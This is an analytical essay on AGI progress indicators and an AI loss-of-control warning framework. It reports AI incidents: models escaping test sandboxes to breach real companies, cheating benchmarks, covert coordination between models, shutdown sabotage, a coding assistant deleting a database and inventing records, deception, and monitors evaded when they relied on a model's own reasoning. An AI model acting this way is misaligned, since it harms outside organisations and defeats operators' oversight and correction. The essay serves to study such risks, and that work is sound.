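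GPT-6 Astra's mathematical ability appears to be real, since OpenAI reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems, which had no answer key to train on. It is less clear how far a score in one subject carries over to another. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's combined index. However, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering, which matters more for automating AI research.

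### How much AI research AI does

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider the assumptions behind long timelines once AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure that seems comparable. It estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If the share kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would pass 50% in about February 2027.

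Whether AI has already crossed RAND's line depends on what "substantially" means. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude studied how people and AI had carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, which is awkward because Claude was rating Claude. "Leads" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on over 90%, but no task reached full autonomy. The share that is substantially automated is therefore 0%, 26% or over 90%, depending on which level counts, and RAND's trigger does not specify one.

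A share of tasks does not show whether research is going faster. The nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks studying this question at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

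This is close to the invented indicator in the previous section, a company that makes a year's usual progress in six months. On METR's central estimate, one company has done this, but at the low end of the range, progress has sped up very little. Newman's slow scenario also has AI doubling the speed of research, though that figure refers to researchers' work, while METR's refers to how fast the models improve. The scenarios would differ in whether the figure keeps rising, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

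An internal Anthropic experiment also provides some evidence about the advanced research work that had no benchmarks. Claude and human researchers each chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The trend is informative, but outsiders cannot rerun the experiment.

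The same problem affects the whole domain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In August, the company's public risk report said the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Neither statement is false, but a reader of the public report would have thought the indicator was further from being met than the company did. Anthropic does publish more than most indicator lists assumed any company would, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accepts that the public needs more information, but the company still decides what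 to publish.

### Real work and the economy

Epoch AI wanted a test closer to an actual job, so it gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. When Epoch first tried a similar test in February, the model failed every task. By October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, received 65% of the available credit.

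In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These are weaknesses of judgment, the part of research that the CSET participants expected AI to take over last. A few tasks at one organization cannot represent all office work, but they show that a model can score nearly perfectly on benchmarks and still produce substandard work.

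Mollick (2026) reaches a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, based on long use of the model. Mollick calls it "almost" AGI for computer work and finds that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

AI revenue and investment are growing fast, but the companies that buy AI show much less change. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, and that Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in a single quarter. Tom's Hardware expects capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon to rise 77% in 2026, to $725 billion. But McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Only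 about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. Revenue reflects customers' expectation that AI will be worth the money, which later profit figures can test.

### Newman's list at the end of 2026

| Indicator | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving in mathematics, science and code | Met | Near-perfect FrontierMath scores; help with open problems |
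| The same methods work on tasks without clear answers | Undecidable | Hong found large gains but substandard work |
| AI handles work that does not fit in a chat window | Met | Computer-use scores; most of the credit on Epoch's tasks |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | Undecidable | Mollick supports the first half; Newman set no level for the second |
| Agents that plan over hours are in widespread use | Undecidable | Common at Anthropic; business surveys rarely separate agents from chatbots |
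| People use AI for longer and longer tasks | Met | Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research work, up from under 1% |
| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | Not met | A quarter of US businesses; flat effect on profits |
| A larger model brings a broad advance | Undecidable | OpenAI credits pretraining along with other methods |
| Spending on data centers grows geometrically | Met | Up 77% in 2026 |
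| One breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | Undecidable | No agreed measure; companies can keep new techniques secret |

Four of the ten indicators are met, one is not, and five cannot be decided. Newman expected "more or less all" of them to be met by now on the fast path. The slow scenario has been less accurate still. In it, agents perform poorly well past 2030, and models find it especially hard to make progress on problems that take people more than a few hours. The fast scenario includes an awkward period in which AI is superhuman at self-contained mathematics and code but still weak at setting research agendas, which describes late 2026 fairly well.

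Adoption is the one indicator that clearly failed, and Newman had partly discounted it. Newman wrote that slow adoption need not mean slow progress toward AGI, as long as the obstacles do not hold up AI development itself. But if adoption is slow because AI still cannot adapt to a job as a new employee would, it is evidence for the slow scenario. The adoption figures do not distinguish between these explanations. Epoch's tests come closer to doing so, because they exclude office politics and regulation and measure only whether the work is good enough.

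## Warning signs of losing control of AI, and what they should trigger

An AI system could meet every item on Newman's list and still do only what its operators allow. A separate list from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, covers the possibility that a system might go beyond what they allow. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorized limits that its operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what it does.

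### Seven indicators and six levels

The think tank borrowed its method from Cold War warning lists. Between April and October 2025, it held four closed discussions with people from AI companies, safety research groups, universities and policy organizations. Its staff also interviewed AI researchers and engineers and ran two tabletop exercises in which participants acted out an AI crisis.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues keep Patton's distinction between indicators and indications, but also count behavior in laboratory experiments as an indication. Researchers designed some of these experiments to provoke the behavior, whereas Patton's officers watched what the Soviets chose to do.

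| Indicator | What the AI system does | A case the framework cites |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues goals its operators did not intend while appearing to comply | Models acted covertly less often when they recognized a test |
| Manipulation | Exploits susceptible people, or works with other AI systems to get around human control | Models learned to single out vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of the total |
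| Deception | Creates false beliefs through misstatement or omission | A coding assistant invented data to hide a mistake |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions or outside help beyond its limits | None under this heading |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues a wrong goal that looked right in training | A game-playing agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin it was meant to collect |
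| Model and behavior drift | Gradually becomes less safe after release | A study of how ChatGPT's behavior changed over time |

The warning levels run from 0 to 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues modeled them on public scales such as Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research environments or controlled evaluations |
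| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in one system; growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; behavior that undermines safety mechanisms |
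| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

"Production" here means real use, not testing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that determining which level the world is at now is beyond the scope of their research.

The leading example from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is hard to assign to a level. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told the operator that nobody could restore the data. They count three indicators in this case: deception, self-preservation and scheming. Three indicators, concealment and measurable harm are all among the conditions for level 4. But they also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like level 2. The right level depends on whether level 4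 requires all of its conditions or just one. The definition leaves this unclear, because it separates most of the conditions with semicolons and puts "and/or" only before the last.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The first was OpenAI, whose models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Fortune (2026), and had been using an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge.

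This led Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left Claude connected. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and Google says the model stopped each time it recognized that the company was real. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Irregular, which ran Google's test and built Anthropic's, said the same issue had affected other AI developers.

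In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It later found a fourth, and by September, after a full assessment, it had concluded that its models showed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model stopped when it realized its target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on. In all four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between AI agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

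The level these incidents reach depends on what "research environment" means. If it refers to where the model was running, they could be level 1. If it refers to where the damage occurred, they were production incidents, because the intruders reached live systems and in one case took several hundred rows of real data. Similar events at four companies would then look like the consistent pattern of level 3. However, several of the incidents share a cause, so they are weaker evidence of a pattern than the same number of unrelated failures would be.

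Classifying the cases as Level 4 again depends on whether the semicolons between its conditions mean "and" or "or". Anthropic's cases include measurable harm but no concealment, so they qualify only if one condition is enough. In OpenAI's case, a generous reader could find three indicators: unauthorized resource acquisition in the breakout, goal misgeneralization in the cheating, and manipulation in the unseen cooperation between models. Level 3 seems the most reasonable reading, since the affected organizations had never agreed to take part in a test. But someone else could defend any answer from 1 to 4, so the scale does not yet meet Pherson's standard of reliability.

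Another incident is harder to attribute to a faulty setup, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given the model internet access on purpose. AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), one of the models, Mythos 5, took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

The seven indicators also leave out recklessness, Anthropic's main finding about the incidents. The closest match is unauthorized resource acquisition, the only indicator to which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had assigned no cases.

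### Do the indicators point to loss of control?

To judge how diagnostic the seven indicators are, an analyst has to compare two scenarios. In one, AI systems are on their way to escaping human control. In the other, they often misbehave because training rewards results, but people can still stop and correct them.

One reason to take these behaviors as signs of the first scenario is that deceiving people or avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, so a capable system may learn to do it without anyone intending this. In testing before its release, for example, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had impaired vision so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that models from several developers independently tried to preserve themselves in experiments, which suggests that such behavior may grow with capability. The incidents of 2026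 showed that some models will also harm real systems to complete a task. When Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The opposing case is that many of the indications partly reflect artificial settings. In the shutdown experiments, researchers reduced but did not eliminate sabotage by some models by stating more clearly that shutdown took priority, so some of the sabotage they had measured came from confusion about conflicting instructions. Anthropic had a related problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the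 result does not show what they would do to a real company.

Small differences between tests can even reverse the trend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of trials, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Less than a month later, AISI ran its own simulations and found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

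Some items on the list would appear in either scenario. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralization, citing a study that found them in about 12% of files. But people write insecure code too, and AI learned from it, so these flaws are weak evidence about control.

Since almost every indicator has occurred somewhere, another laboratory example should change few opinions. Concealment, unseen coordination or a goal beyond the assigned task would be more informative in a system that nobody had set up to provoke such behavior. Anthropic found none of these in its four cases, which is some evidence for the milder scenario, though OpenAI's message board is some evidence against it.

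The absence of a warning sign is reassuring only if someone would have noticed the sign had it appeared. The fourth Anthropic incident took place in January 2026, a month before the framework came out, and the company discovered it in August. Anthropic's first search had missed the incident, even though the model had hidden nothing. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions either.

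### When the target learns the list

Pherson Associates warn that "targets learn your indicators and adapt." A drug maker has to find out what the police are watching for, but an AI system can adapt without seeing the indicators. If developers train a model against every sign of misbehavior they detect, they favor both models that behave well and models whose misbehavior escapes detection, and both produce a clean record. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an experiment in which safety training left a model's planted bad behavior in place and sometimes taught the model to hide it better. Anthropic acknowledges that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

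A model can also mislead a monitor without trying to hide. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its incidents. Those that review the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they relied on that reasoning and treated the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. A list of warning signs should therefore include some that do not depend on the model's own account, such as unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permission.

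### For and against tripwires

A tripwire is an indicator tied in advance to a fixed response. Supporters argue for settling the response early because, by the time a sign appears, a company may have a product to launch and a competitor to beat. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want governments and companies to agree on their responses before critical thresholds are crossed. AI companies have adopted the idea in their safety policies, which name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one requires.

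Sarma and colleagues argue against tying automatic responses to thresholds. They say thresholds are hard to specify, people dispute whether a system has reached them, and AI has already crossed some without any change in policy. Yet they also recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the 50% share of AI research discussed earlier. The two positions are compatible because a trigger for reassessment doesn't commit anyone to a particular response. That also makes it easier to evade than an automatic response, since an organization can reassess and then carry on as before.

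### The "Critical" rating

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a good test of both views. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security standards good enough for a Critical model. An internal group makes recommendations, company leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

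The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it. In expert-led trials, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

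Irregular, an outside tester, also found a sharp improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra solved none of the "Elite" ones. On CyScenarioBench, another of the firm's tests, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Astra also solved 20 of 22 smaller, well-defined tasks at least once.

OpenAI's response to the tripwire began on August 6, when it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in part of the training of the company's latest models and a longer hold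 on its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28 and confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra broadly on September 3, less than a month after the first announcement.

Supporters of tripwires can point out that the threshold led to a prompt public warning and a requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools. Opponents can reply that "halt further development" meant only a partial pause in practice, since smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. The threshold's effect is also hard to judge, because OpenAI began the two-week pause after the Hugging Face breach and might have paused without any framework.

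The weakness was visible in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 document, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had promised to stop until it had written a standard, but it could decide both what the standard would be and whether Astra met it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company also announced that it was rewriting the framework just as its models were reaching the thresholds. There may be good reasons to revise a document that dates mostly from 2023, but a commitment is supposed to hold when models reach the thresholds.

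RAND's objections therefore look half right. The threshold was loosely worded, since it didn't specify how many systems count as "many", but there was little dispute over whether Astra had reached it. OpenAI's practices did change, but the fixed response did not hold.

### False alarms and late ones

False alarms waste money and time and erode goodwill. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It also warns customers that the safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. If this happens too often, people will look for ways around the safeguards.

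Late alarms can do much more harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that by level 4, the systems may already be in use at scale and may act faster than people can respond. Even the Critical threshold was late in one respect, because the models that breached Hugging Face were all below it. Astra, the first model rated Critical, had no part in the breach.

Responding to an alarm is worthwhile when the probability that it is real exceeds F / (F + L), where F is the loss from responding to a false alarm and L is the loss from failing to respond to a real one. This assumes that a timely response prevents the harm. If L is 19 times F, the cutoff is 5%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. By this rule, that is reasonable if the loss from the worst case is at least 19 times the loss from taking precautions.

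Companies may judge this trade-off differently, because they bear most of the losses from false alarms, while outsiders bear much of the harm from late ones. This is a reason to let someone else set the tripwires. In an August letter about the incidents, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose.

The rule also suggests that fixed responses work best when a mistaken response does little harm and is easy to undo. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Such a pause meets both conditions, so nobody needs to debate it first. Halting the development of a flagship model is far more disruptive, and the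 people who must decide have strong incentives to conclude that the alarm does not apply.
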